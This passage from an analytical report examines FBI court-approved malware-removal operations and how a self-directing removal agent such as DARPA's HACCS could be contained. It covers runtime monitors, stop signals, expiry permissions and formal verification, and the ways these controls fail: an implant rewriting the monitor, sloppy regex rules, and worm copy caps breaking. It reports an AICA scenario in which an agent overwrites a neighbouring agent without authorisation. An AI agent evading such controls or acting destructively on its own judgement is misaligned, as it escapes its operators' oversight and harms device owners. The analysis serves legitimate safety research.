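Owners could easily undo this protection by accident. The FBI advised them to begin with a factory reset, which removes the new firewall rule and restores the default password. The Justice Department warned that an owner who reset the router without changing that password would leave it open to reinfection.

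The botnet survived, and the security company Trend Micro found that its operator had moved infected devices to new command servers, which SecurityWeek dates to early February 2024. The botnet also included Raspberry Pi computers and rented servers in data centres. Trend Micro counted more than 350 data-centre addresses that were still compromised, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT28 and crooks are still using the Moobot botnet*. Many of these servers had contacted the old command server and later the new one. According to SecurityWeek, legal constraints had most likely prevented a thorough clean-up of all the routers. Trend Micro also found a second botnet on some of the same Ubiquiti routers, so a router could still be infected after Moobot was removed.

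Operators also reacted when the FBI removed malware from the KV botnet, a set of outdated Cisco and NetGear routers that Chinese state hackers used to hide their location. A judge signed the warrant on 6 December 2023. *KV-Botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs at the telecoms company Lumen, describes a spike in the targeting of one line of NetGear firewalls and attributes it to the FBI's action. The operators began to restructure the botnet at about the same time.

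### PlugX and its self-delete command

The version of PlugX that the FBI removed spread between Windows computers on USB drives and contacted a single IP address written into its code. Aimé and Meslay, who worked for the French security company Sekoia, took over that address in September 2023 for $7 (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). Over six months, their server received connections from more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries, but from only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. Changes in the infected computers' IP addresses probably explain much of the difference.

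Aimé and Meslay found two ways to clean a computer. One was to send PlugX its own self-delete command, which took a single reply from the server, the same for every computer, but didn't clean infected USB drives. The other took six replies to place a new program on the computer and run it. This program could also clean an infected drive, but only if it was plugged in at the time. The researchers called this method "very intrusive" because it rearranged the folders on the drive and deleted data that PlugX had gathered there. To reduce the risks, the international campaign mainly used the self-delete command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

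The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant* describes the American procedure. A French police agency already had access to the server. When an infected computer made contact, the server requested its IP address and, if the address was American, sent the self-delete command. PlugX then deleted the files it had created and the registry entries that launched it when Windows started. Next, it wrote a temporary script and stopped running. The script deleted the program, its folder and then itself.

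A judge issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024, and the FBI renewed it for about two weeks at a time. The ninth and last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. But in the affidavit, the FBI described counting the devices it had sent the command to, and mentioned no check that each removal had worked. A computer that stops contacting the server may be clean, switched off, disconnected or broken, and it is impossible to tell which from the server.

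At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the final count of cleaned computers. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a success rate, because one computer can appear under many addresses in 15 months.

Sekoia's international figures are also hard to interpret because they don't show why the campaign sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Several infected computers may have shared an address, some commands may have failed, and a computer could catch PlugX again from an uncleaned USB drive.

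Lack of permission limited the campaign's reach more than technical difficulty did. Sekoia built the campaign's portal in one week. Thirty-four countries asked for its records of infected addresses and 22 showed interest in remote cleaning, but only ten went ahead. The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers* dates the start of the French-led operation to 18 July 2024, ten months after Sekoia took over the address. The six countries that French authorities named as having cleaned devices were all in Europe, while Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States had the most infections.

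Sekoia worried about the legal risk of cleaning computers by itself, so it left the decision to national authorities. They returned a list of networks where cleaning was acceptable and could then get access for three months, according to The Record. Filtering by country alone was too crude, because a computer in one country may connect to the internet through another. The FBI relied on the reported IP address and could misidentify a computer's country in the same way.

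The FBI got permission to delay notifying American owners about the operation until 11 January 2025, arguing that publicity would let the hackers change the malware before the clean-up was complete. It then planned to ask internet providers to pass the notice on to their customers, and to publish its own notice online. A household whose computer the FBI cleaned in late August could have waited more than four months to be told.

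### Operation Masquerade

Masquerade involved a different kind of compromise. When someone types a website's name, the router passes the request to a Domain Name System (DNS) server, which returns the site's numerical address. According to the Justice Department, the GRU exploited known vulnerabilities to steal passwords for thousands of TP-Link routers, then changed many routers' settings to send these requests to its own servers. For selected victims, those servers returned the address of a site imitating a real service such as Microsoft Outlook, and the GRU collected the victims' passwords.

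In CyberScoop's *Inside the FBI’s router takedown that cut off APT28’s ‘tremendous access’*, Brett Leatherman, the assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, explained that the hackers installed no malware on the routers. The FBI therefore had no implant to delete or to send its commands through. The announcement doesn't describe how the commands reached the routers. That detail would help in judging removal agents, which may also have to get into devices without using an implant.

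The commands collected evidence of the GRU's activity and reset the DNS setting, so each router again used its internet provider's servers. They also blocked the hackers' original way in. The Justice Department reported that the operation did not collect users' content or affect the routers' normal functions. The reset would not have restored a DNS server that a household had chosen itself, for example to filter websites for children.

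MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US military, helped with testing and validation. None of the other announcements credits an outside laboratory with this work. However, the announcement does not include the results or the number of routers, models or firmware versions. CyberScoop reported more than 18,000 compromised routers worldwide, but the operation covered only those in the United States.

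Owners can undo the changes by pressing the router's reset button or logging in to its settings page. A reset probably reopens the hackers' way in, in which case the router needs new firmware to stay safe. The Justice Department advised owners to replace routers that the manufacturer no longer supports.

Leatherman described Masquerade as the latest of four FBI operations, each going further than the last. In 2018, the FBI seized a web domain that infected routers in the VPNFilter botnet used to communicate. By 2026, it was changing settings on the routers themselves and blocking the hackers from returning.

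### Gootloader

Criminals spread the Gootloader malware through fake legal documents on hacked websites that run WordPress, a common program for publishing web pages. They sold ransomware gangs access to infected computers. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced the removal of Gootloader from over 100 servers, including WordPress sites, and the seizure of American domain names.

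Europol, the European Union's police agency, gave different totals. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports that police took down 14 servers and 218 domains connected to Gootloader and cleaned 681 infected websites. The counts probably measure different things, since one server can host several websites and Europol's figures come from an operation by nine countries.

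Cleaning a website stops it from infecting new visitors but does not remove the malware from computers that already have it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The authorities relied on warning the victims of these infections. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malicious activity online, worked with internet providers and response teams to identify the infected computers and help with the warnings.

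In June 2026, police from four countries, including the FBI, and private partners carried out a related but much larger operation against SocGholish, another malware network that used hacked WordPress sites. The Shadowserver Foundation counted 14,971 cleaned sites. Remote or assisted clean-up can therefore reach many websites, but judging its safety would also require a count of the sites that broke.

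### What "extensively tested" leaves out

The Justice Department described both the GRU router operation and Masquerade as "extensively tested". The phrase means that someone first tried the commands on the relevant kind of router, but it doesn't specify the number of models, firmware versions, trials or failures. It also doesn't specify whether the test routers were idle or busy, which strongly affected the kernel exploits that Zeng and colleagues measured.

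The FBI was a little more specific about the KV botnet, though it still gave no number of trials or failure rate. An agent swore in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* that the FBI had tested deletion on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had identified in the botnet. If deletion failed, the warrant allowed the FBI to make any remaining KV malware communicate only with itself. The FBI did not plan to remove other malware from the routers.

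Tests on laboratory devices may also miss what happens on a device that has been in use for years. Before its 2023 operation against Snake, a Russian spying program, the FBI examined some of the infected computers in person with their owners' consent, according to a Justice Department affidavit. That access helped it develop its method of controlling Snake. Examining computers this way is a good way to learn about real infections, but it requires owners who know about the infections and cooperate.

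An affidavit for a search warrant describes tests run before the search. The Justice Department relied on such tests when it gave its assurance that the PlugX commands did not affect legitimate functions. None of the published accounts describes checking a sample of the cleaned devices afterwards, for example to see whether they still worked a week later.

Searches found no independent reports that any of these operations damaged a device. This is moderately reassuring because the operations were widely publicized and the FBI sent notices, so if hundreds of routers had failed on the same day, some owners or internet providers would probably have complained. Scattered failures could still have gone unnoticed, as with Wifatch.

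Even if the FBI had checked 4,258 separate computers after the PlugX operation and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.07%, at 95% confidence. In a botnet of 500,000 devices, that rate would mean about 350 failures.

### How far the evidence extends to a removal agent

In several of these operations, the FBI's main safeguard was that its commands worked only on infected devices. Only a computer running PlugX could carry out PlugX's self-delete command, and only routers in the KV botnet could receive the FBI's commands to the botnet. The FBI therefore ran almost no risk of changing a clean device. An agent that enters through a known vulnerability lacks this safeguard, because clean devices can have the same vulnerability. Masquerade may be a closer precedent for such an agent, but it's hard to tell without details of how the FBI got in.

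A fixed command is also much easier to test, because the FBI could rehearse the exact steps it would later trigger on every computer. If an agent can choose among ten actions at each of five steps, it has 100,000 possible sequences, and a successful test of one is little evidence about the rest. The agent would also have to run on the device or on another device nearby. The FBI told the court in the KV case that it was not asking to install software on the routers, and described deleting malware and changing settings as less invasive.

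Each operation dealt with one malware family or a narrow range of equipment, whereas HACCS was meant to work across most of the internet. The published accounts do not describe any FBI command that moved from one device to another inside a home, so they provide no evidence on lateral movement or on how software should decide whether a neighbouring device is safe to enter.

Court-approved operations have shown that investigators can disable malware on thousands of devices without the owners' help and without known damage, when the change is small and people have tested it beforehand. If an agent were restricted to commands like the ones used in these operations, that record would be evidence that such commands can work safely. Showing that the agent can choose the right command for each device would still require separate evidence.

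## How can a self-directing agent be kept within limits?

Unlike the fixed commands that the FBI tested in advance, a self-directing agent can take more routes through a stranger's home network than anyone can test. The agent's rules of operation therefore have to hold on every route.

### The limits HACCS asked for

The HACCS rules had to cover when the agent should stop, how it should exit cleanly and how it could move inside a network. DARPA wanted to confine that movement by "lateral movement boxing". The rules would also specify whether the agent could act in a power grid or a factory, and whether it could stay for a limited time to keep new implants out. Neither the solicitation nor the briefing by Keromytis gives the time limit in hours or days.

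The solicitation contains no sample rules. In the first 16-month phase, agents were to move through ten simulated networks, but the schedule set no target for the rules. Teams were to write the rules in a precise formal language in the second phase and verify them in the third.

Even a simple boundary such as "stay inside the home network" is hard to define, because DARPA was also interested in reaching household devices through the cloud services they use. A camera maker's cloud server belongs to the manufacturer and may serve thousands of other homes, so the rules must state whether the agent may pass through it. Other limits depend on information the agent may not have. For example, an agent told to stay out of clinics has to know which networks belong to them. DARPA expected the fingerprinting teams to supply such information, so if they got it wrong, the agent would misapply the rules.

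Stealth was not a priority for HACCS, which makes containment easier. An agent that doesn't have to hide can keep a readable log, identify itself to other agents and check for stop orders at a fixed address. A NATO research group designed an agent that would run on a military vehicle or aircraft and fight malware there. The group's report, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), makes stealth a requirement because enemy malware will try to destroy the agent. The more an agent disguises its communications, the harder it is for its operators to be sure a stop order will get through.

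### Checking each action before the agent takes it

AICA's design separates planning from action. The agent works out what is happening on the vehicle's computers, draws up possible responses, chooses one and carries it out. It then compares the actual effects with the intended ones and adjusts the plan if they differ.

A runtime monitor can check each action an agent plans before the agent takes it. *REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for an AICA-style agent. The planner sends the monitor each proposed action with its source and target, and the monitor passes on only the actions that a database of rules permits. People who know the network write the rules, and the planner can't loosen them because it has no access to the database.

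The rules sort actions into those the agent may take by itself, those that need a person's confirmation, and those it must never take. The monitor refuses any action that no rule covers. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies. In one example, a rule against deleting anything in a folder overrides another that allows deletion in a subfolder. This is safe, but nobody can add an exception to a broad ban without rewriting the ban.

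Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that refusing by default burdens rule writers, who must anticipate every action they want to allow. The researchers demonstrated the monitor with two rules for a web system and two for a network-management system. Four rules are enough to show how the mechanism works, but a home full of unfamiliar devices would need many more.

A monitor also depends on the planner's description of the world. If the planner misclassifies a heart monitor as a printer, a ban on touching medical devices won't protect it. Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up. Twenty restarts of a router amount to an outage even though each one is only a brief nuisance, so the monitor has to keep count. REGARD lets rule-writers attach custom code to a rule, and that code could do the counting.

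It is also unclear where a removal agent's monitor should run. REGARD uses a web server and a graph database, which is probably too much for a cheap camera. A monitor on the operator's computer would be out of the implant's reach, but the agent would need a connection for every action. A smaller monitor on the camera would work offline, but an implant with full control of the camera could alter it. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) proposes keeping the agent outside the operating system it protects, in a container that someone has installed beforehand, but a stranger's camera has no such container.

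### What happens when the agent loses contact

Some controls keep working when the agent can't reach its operator, and others fail just when the operator needs them.

| Control | What it limits | If contact is lost |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted targets and actions | Where the agent goes and what it does | Still works, but nobody can correct a mistake in it |
| Expiry time | How long the agent stays | Still works if the agent counts its own running time, since the device's clock may be wrong |
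| Cap on copies | How far the agent spreads | Fails if the copies must count one another |
| Cap on rate | How much traffic each copy sends | Still works |
| Runtime monitor | Each proposed action | Works only if it runs locally, and must refuse anything that needs a person's confirmation |
| Log | Nothing directly, but it helps people find faults | Stays on the device and may disappear in a restart |
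| Staged release | How many devices a fault can reach | No new stage begins, but agents already released carry on |
| Stop signal | Agents that are already running | Never arrives |

The Xerox worms of the early 1980s tested several of these controls. *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that spread across more than 100 office computers, loading only onto idle machines that accepted them. To reassure the machines' users, the researchers left out the code needed to write to a disk, so even a malfunctioning worm could not damage anyone's files. A removal agent could be limited in the same way, for example by leaving out any code for replacing a device's firmware.

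A stop signal can prevent further damage, but it can't repair a device that has already failed. When an apparently corrupted worm crashed machines overnight, researchers could not reach every computer because some were in locked rooms. They halted every running copy with a single message, using a stop signal they had built in. By then 100 machines had crashed, and someone had to restart each of them by hand.

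Shoch and Hupp also found that a cap on copies can fail when the network splits. Suppose a worm may occupy two machines, and a fault cuts the connection between them. Each copy can no longer detect the other and starts a replacement on another machine, so four machines are running the worm when the connection returns. A removal agent could avoid this with a fixed allowance of devices that it can share with its copies but never increase. If it starts with permission to enter three devices and gives one of those permissions to a copy, the total remains three even if the two lose contact.

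The researchers later added a separate program that monitored the worms from outside, logged their changes and could shut down any that grew too large. A copy that repeatedly failed to receive messages from the others treated itself as faulty and deleted itself. After the initial test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month. But the researchers could monitor the whole network, while a removal agent's operators can't see inside a home network unless the agent reports to them.

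AICA's designers expect an agent to do more when it loses contact. De Lucia and colleagues describe an invented scenario, lasting about 28 seconds, in which an agent detects possible malware and asks its control centre what to do. When neither the control centre nor two neighbouring agents answer, the agent diverts the suspected malware into a decoy system, although it isn't confident that the threat is real. One neighbour then replies late, with an invalid signature. The agent treats that neighbour as compromised and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

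Letting an agent destroy a neighbour that appears to have sent a message with an invalid signature is risky, even on a battlefield. The invalid signature shows that the message can't be trusted, but not who sent it. An enemy could send a crude forgery in the neighbour's name and get one friendly agent to destroy another.

An agent working on someone else's device should be allowed to do less when it loses contact with its operator. The operator could enforce this by signing a permission that expires after, for example, ten minutes, which the agent must renew to keep working. If the operator stops renewing permissions, every agent halts within ten minutes, even if the stop signal never reaches it. However, a poor connection could end a removal halfway through, so the agent should make only changes that it can finish or undo within seconds.

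Releasing an agent in stages limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Suppose an agent breaks 2% of the devices it enters. In a first stage of 100 devices, it would break two on average and have an 87% chance of breaking at least one. If it were released to 500,000 devices at once, it would break about 10,000. Staging works only if the operators learn of the failures and wait long enough between stages for slow ones to appear. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise introducing autonomous agents in stages, according to AI CERTS's *Five Eyes Warn*.

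### One agent in one home

A hypothetical home has a router, an infected camera, a clean storage device and a heart monitor. The agent has entered the router through a known vulnerability. The router's traffic records show that the camera is contacting three command servers and that the storage device is only receiving backups. The agent can't identify the heart monitor, which sends a short encrypted message to a cloud service every minute. It guesses, with 60% confidence, that the device is a weather station.

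The agent's operators have given it these rules:

- Enter only devices that are sending botnet traffic, and only with an exploit that has passed tests on the same model and software version.
- On an infected device, stop the implant and change nothing else.
- Don't enter, probe or cut off a device without at least 95% confidence about what it is.
- On the router, read traffic records and block command servers, but change nothing else.
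- Leave after two hours, or after ten minutes without contact, and remove any blocks first.
- Refuse every action that these rules don't allow.

The planner looks for a way to disable the implant, and the monitor checks each step.

| Proposed action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the unidentified device | Refused | The probe might disrupt it |
| Enter the storage device and use it to reach the camera | Refused | The storage device is clean |
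| Enter the camera through a memory-corruption flaw | Refused | The camera has one of two software versions, and the exploit passed tests on only one |
| Block two of the command servers at the router | Allowed | No other device in the home contacts them |
| Block the third command server | Refused | It shares an address with the heart monitor's cloud service, and this router can block an address only for the whole home |
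| Remove the two blocks and leave | Required | Two hours have passed |

The implant runs throughout the visit. It loses contact with two of its three servers for two hours, but can still receive commands from the third. The household gains nothing from the intrusion on its router. The agent's operators learn which software version they need to test, so a second visit might succeed.

Looser rules would disable the implant in some homes and do harm in others. If there is a 70% chance that the camera has the tested version, and the exploit always crashes the other one, allowing the exploit would carry a 30% chance of crashing the camera and a 70% chance of entering it. If the agent needed only 50% confidence to cut off a device, it could block the third server. That would silence the implant but also disconnect the heart monitor, which the agent would wrongly record as a weather station.

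In most homes the unidentified device would probably be something harmless, such as a weather station, and the cautious rule would leave the implant running for no benefit. But the agent can't tell which homes those are. A router that could block an address for the camera alone would help more than a looser rule, because the agent could then cut the camera off from all three servers without affecting the heart monitor.

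The rule about removing blocks also has a drawback. The operators could leave the blocks in place for another week, as Keromytis allowed in principle, which would help in a home where the agent had blocked every server, but only until that week ended.

### How the limits can fail

The example assumes that the agent's map of the home stays correct. Home routers usually assign each device an address for a limited time, so the camera's address could later belong to a phone. The infection can also spread during the visit, and Keromytis told bidders that the botnets in the HACCS tests would do so. The agent should therefore check a device's identity again just before acting on it.

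A rule can also allow more than its author intended. "Any device the router can reach" might include an employer's office network if someone in the house works from home over a VPN. A slip in notation can have a similar effect. REGARD matches its rules with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Suppose a rule-writer wants to allow entry only to the device at 192.168.1.2 but doesn't mark where the address ends in the pattern. The pattern also matches addresses ending in 20 to 29 and in 200 to 254, so the rule covers 66 possible devices on that network. Even a monitor that works correctly and refuses everything not permitted would allow entry to all 66.

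An agent may also be unable to leave a device. It might close the port it needs to leave, or the device might crash before the agent finishes cleaning up. Keeping the agent only in memory helps, because restarting the device then removes it. But a blocking rule saved in the router's settings would survive the restart, with no agent left to delete it. It is safer to keep the rule in memory too, or give it an expiry time that the router enforces by itself.

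Two removal agents in the same home could mistake each other for malware, since both break into devices and interfere with other software. They could also undo each other's work. For example, if one agent saves the router's settings and the other then adds a block, the block disappears when the first agent restores its saved copy. ISACA's *Autonomous Red vs Blue Teaming* lists false feedback loops and service disruptions among the risks of automated attack and defence without human oversight. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls for a clear procedure for handing control between an agent and a remote centre, and for coordination when both are active. Agents from different countries would need a similar arrangement, but their operators might not know about each other.

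An agent could leave a marker to show other agents that it is at work. But malware could copy a simple marker to keep removal agents away. Bontchev saw the same weakness in Cohen's maintenance virus. Signing the marker and tying it to one device and a short period would make it harder to misuse.

The botnet's operator might also capture an agent. An implant with full control of a camera can read the memory of any agent that enters the camera, including its exploits and secret keys. An agent should therefore carry only the exploit it needs, and a key that can check orders but not issue them, so that stealing the key would not help the operator forge orders to other agents. Orders should also carry a timestamp, so that agents can reject a valid order that someone has recorded and sent again later.

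Kott and colleagues warn that an enemy could create false agents to influence the real ones. They recommend a security chip that checks an agent's software, but note that current chips check it only when the computer starts and can miss later tampering. Many household devices have no such chip. A removal agent that takes no advice from other agents avoids much of the danger from false ones, although a botnet's operator could still lure it with a fake infected device.

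### Acting or waiting on someone else's device

Kott and colleagues accept that an AICA agent may break the computer it is defending or delete important data. They argue that its operators must weigh this risk against the "death or destruction caused by the enemy" if the agent does nothing. If acting has a 5% chance of disabling a vehicle and waiting has a 40% chance of losing it to malware, acting is the better choice. The army that chose to install the agent bears the loss either way.

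AICA may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides, and may move only between friendly computers and only in exceptional, well-specified conditions. Kott and colleagues argue that the old objections to "good viruses" don't apply to it because it spreads only to authorised and cooperative machines and works only in military environments. Kott later extended the idea to self-driving cars and industrial robots but kept the condition that the machines be authorised and cooperative. A stranger's camera doesn't meet that condition, so the objections still apply to an agent that removes malware from it.

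The costs and benefits also go to different people. Suppose an attack by 500,000 cameras would cost its victims $1 million, and each camera contributes equally. Disabling one implant then prevents about $2 of damage. If entering a $100 camera has a 0.1% chance of destroying it, the expected cost is $0.10, or $1.08 at the 1.08% risk in the earlier estimate that allowed for misidentified devices. The benefit exceeds the cost in both cases, but the camera's owner bears the cost and the attack's victims get nearly all the benefit.

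The calculation also requires information about what the agent might break. An army knows what the computers in its vehicles do, but a removal agent can't tell whether a camera is monitoring a garden or a sick child. Kott writes that users should accept AICA if they judge its advantages greater than its risks, but the camera's owner isn't given that choice. Without the owner's consent, a court or government would have to accept the risk on the owner's behalf.

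Waiting is also less dangerous in a home than on a battlefield. A compromised vehicle may put its crew in immediate danger, whereas one more camera makes little difference to a botnet of 500,000 devices. An agent that is unsure about a device should therefore usually leave the device alone. But if the agent skips 30% of the devices, 150,000 remain in the botnet, enough for a serious attack.

Human confirmation could recover some of those devices. Kott argues that people are too slow to intervene usefully while AICA is fighting malware, and compares them to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car in an emergency. That argument is much weaker for a removal agent, because an implant that has been on a camera for months can usually wait another hour. The difficulty is the number of decisions. At two minutes each, reviewing all 500,000 devices would take about 16,700 hours, or eight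 years of one person's work. Reviewing only the most doubtful 5% would take about 830 hours, which a small team could do in a few weeks.

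## What can be proved about a removal agent?

Formal verification can show that an agent follows its rules on every route through a home network, including the many routes that nobody can test. Whether this protects the owner of an infected camera depends on the camera, the rules and the information the agent starts with.

### What a proof consists of

Suppose an agent is allowed to restart a camera only once. The specification is the statement "no run contains more than one restart command", written in formal logic. The model is a mathematical description of the agent's program and the computer it runs on, including what each instruction does to memory. The assumptions are statements accepted without proof, for example that no other program alters the agent's memory. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model and the assumptions to the specification.

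A long proof can contain mistakes, so researchers write it in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) points out that many security tools enforce simple policies through complex mechanisms, whose bugs can undo the protection. With a proof assistant, people need to trust only a small checker and the specification, however complicated the proof is.

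Proofs vary in strength. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes automatic tools that analyse millions of lines of code but prove only simple properties, such as the absence of one kind of crash. Interactive proof assistants can prove that a program does exactly what its specification requires, but they need experts and at the time had been used on programs of up to about 100,000 lines. The paper stresses that a proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and that the proved property may be weaker than users need.

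### What HACCS asked for

DARPA wanted "correct-by-construction or equivalent assurances" for its agents. In correct-by-construction development, programmers generate code from a precise description, using tools that rule out certain errors or produce a proof along with the code. Keromytis also suggested contract-based programming, in which each part of a program has a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees if those requirements are met. A function that blocks an address at the router might require the address to be on a list of those it may block, and guarantee that the block expires within two hours. Developers can then verify the function by itself and check separately that any code that calls it meets its requirements.

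The target for verified code rose from 30% in the first phase to 75% in the second and finally to 95%. The teams also had to formally specify and then verify the rules of operation. DARPA described its metrics as only "indicative of expected progress".

DARPA did not define "verified". For code, it could mean proving that the code never reads outside its own memory, or proving that it does its whole job correctly, which is much harder. For the rules, it could mean showing that they don't contradict one another, or that the agent always obeys them. Searches found no public figure for how much of any HACCS agent's code the teams verified. The plans in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) include testing the agents but do not mention proofs.

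### Proving a boundary and a deadline

Consider an agent with two rules: act only on permitted devices, and stop at a deadline. Let *S* be the set of permitted devices, *T* the deadline, and *R* the set of all runs the agent could produce, where a run is a sequence of actions. The safety property is:

for all *r* ∈ *R* and all *a* in *r*: target(*a*) ∈ *S* and time(*a*) ≤ *T*

In words, in every possible run, the target of each action is in the permitted set and no action occurs after the deadline.

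The agent has a planner, which may be an AI model that nobody can verify, and a small runtime monitor that checks each action the planner proposes. Let *d* be the longest possible delay between the monitor's approval and the action. At time *t*, the monitor allows action *a* only if:

target(*a*) ∈ *S* and *t* + *d* ≤ *T*

Without *d*, the monitor could approve an action just before the deadline and the agent could carry it out just after.

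The proof is by induction on the number of actions. A run with no actions breaks neither rule. Suppose the first *n* actions of a run obey the rules. The next action can occur only if the monitor allowed it, so its target is in *S* and it occurs no later than *t* + *d*, which is no later than *T*. The first *n* + 1 actions therefore obey the rules too. Repeating this step covers runs of any length.

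The proof makes no use of the planner's reasoning, so the property holds even if the planner is badly mistaken or hostile. Developers have to verify only the monitor and the code that connects it to the rest of the agent. But the proof depends on several assumptions:

- Every action goes through the monitor.
- Nothing else can change the monitor, *S* or *T* during the run.
- The clock is correct, and the delay never exceeds *d*.

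The property is also weaker than it may look. An agent that does nothing satisfies it. A late agent can't remove its block from the router, because that would be an action after the deadline. An expiry time enforced by the router would solve this, but the proof would then depend on the router.

### What verification achieved on drones and a helicopter

The best evidence that proofs can protect real machines comes from an earlier DARPA programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS, 2012–2017). Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a "red team" of professional testers tried to break in. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the red team took control of all the original research vehicles in February 2013. The team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer.

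The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would reject any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that its motor controller would eventually act on every valid message it received. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team could not break in, even with six weeks, all the source code and a place in the design meetings.

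For the next phase, the researchers added seL4, a microkernel (a very small kernel) that controls access to memory and communication between programs. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) explains that seL4's proofs cover about 10,000 lines of code. They show that the kernel behaves as specified, and that a program running on it can't gain extra authority or change another program's data without permission.

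The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, and gave the red team full administrator rights in the one that ran the camera software. The red team destroyed the camera software in mid-air but could not affect the flight. In February 2017, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely. DARPA later invited everyone at the DEF CON hacking conference to attack the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

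The same red team had broken into the original vehicles, so its later failures are strong evidence that the new software was much more secure. But the tests excluded some attacks, such as radio jamming and physical access to the drone. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between seL4's theorems and the security of the whole vehicle was informal.

HACMS also produced a verified "geofence" monitor, similar to the two-rule agent, that overrides the rest of the software if an aircraft is about to leave its permitted area. On the helicopter, seL4 protected the monitor from tampering, so a proof supported the assumption that nothing else could change it.

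### When the implant controls the host

In HACMS, the verified kernel controlled what the attackers' code could do, but a removal agent running on an infected camera has no such protection. The implant may control the camera's kernel, and could then rewrite the monitor, add devices to *S* or turn back the clock. The proof would still be valid, but its assumptions would be false on that camera, so it would guarantee nothing there.

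Even seL4's proofs depend on many assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the hardware is correct and hasn't been tampered with, that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that devices with direct access to memory, such as some network cards, don't overwrite the kernel. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that running a verified kernel doesn't make the whole system verified, and that "verified" doesn't mean free of bugs.

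Those developers could inspect their own kernel and choose their hardware. A removal agent's developers would have to model firmware they may never have seen and an implant designed to resist removal. A proof about the agent's own code also doesn't cover what happens inside the program it attacks. A memory-corruption exploit makes that program behave in ways its source code doesn't define, so predicting the result requires an exact model of the device's memory.

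The assumptions are much more realistic if the monitor runs on the operators' own computer, perhaps on seL4. The proof could then cover every command the operators send, but not what the camera does with a command or any code that keeps running on the camera without contacting the operators. This is probably the most convincing design for the boundary and the deadline, as long as the agent can stay connected.

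### How harm can occur without breaking the rules

The permitted set *S* depends on fingerprinting, so the monitor can check that a device is in the set but not that it belongs there. Suppose agents enter 500,000 devices, all of them in *S*, and the exploit disrupts 5% of those that are misidentified, as in the earlier estimate. The table treats HACCS's accuracy targets as the share of these devices that fingerprinting identifies correctly.

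| Accuracy | Misidentified devices | Misidentified devices disrupted | Actions that break the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (phase 1 target) | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 90% (phase 2 target) | 50,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 95% (phase 3 target) | 25,000 | 1,250 | 0 |

The theorem is true in every row, and verifying more of the agent's code would not reduce the number of disrupted devices. Developers could also prove that the monitor enforces the earlier rule about 95% confidence in a device's identity. But only tests on real devices can show whether identifications made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

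A theorem can include the error rates as assumptions. If fingerprinting identifies devices correctly 95% of the time, and the risk of disruption is 0.1% for those devices and 5% for the others, as in the earlier estimate, the agent would be expected to disrupt about 1,725 of the 500,000 devices. This guarantee is more useful to a court or government because it quantifies the harm, but its accuracy depends on how well those rates were measured.

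"Does not disrupt the owner" is harder to specify than a boundary. One could require that the camera always behave, as far as its owner can tell, as if the agent had never entered. Checking this means comparing a run with the agent to a run without it, and the monitor can observe only the first. Researchers have proved a property of this general form for seL4: one program can't learn what another is doing without permission. But they had the kernel's full source code, and their proof does not cover timing problems, such as stuttering video, that a camera's owner would notice.

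Developers could instead prove narrower limits, for example that the agent never writes to permanent storage, never orders a restart and never uses more than one megabyte of memory. These limits are useful, but a camera with only half a megabyte free could still fail. An owner might also object to a change that meets every limit, such as switching off a remote-login service they use.

### What the unverified 5% could contain

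If an agent has 20,000 lines of code, the final HACCS target allows 1,000 of them to remain unverified. Those lines could include the code that carries out actions, which might bypass the monitor, or the parsers, which convert incoming data into a form the program can use. DARPA's *HACMS* attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers, and a removal agent has to read replies from devices that an enemy may control. Unless the unverified code is isolated from the rest, a memory error in it could overwrite the monitor.

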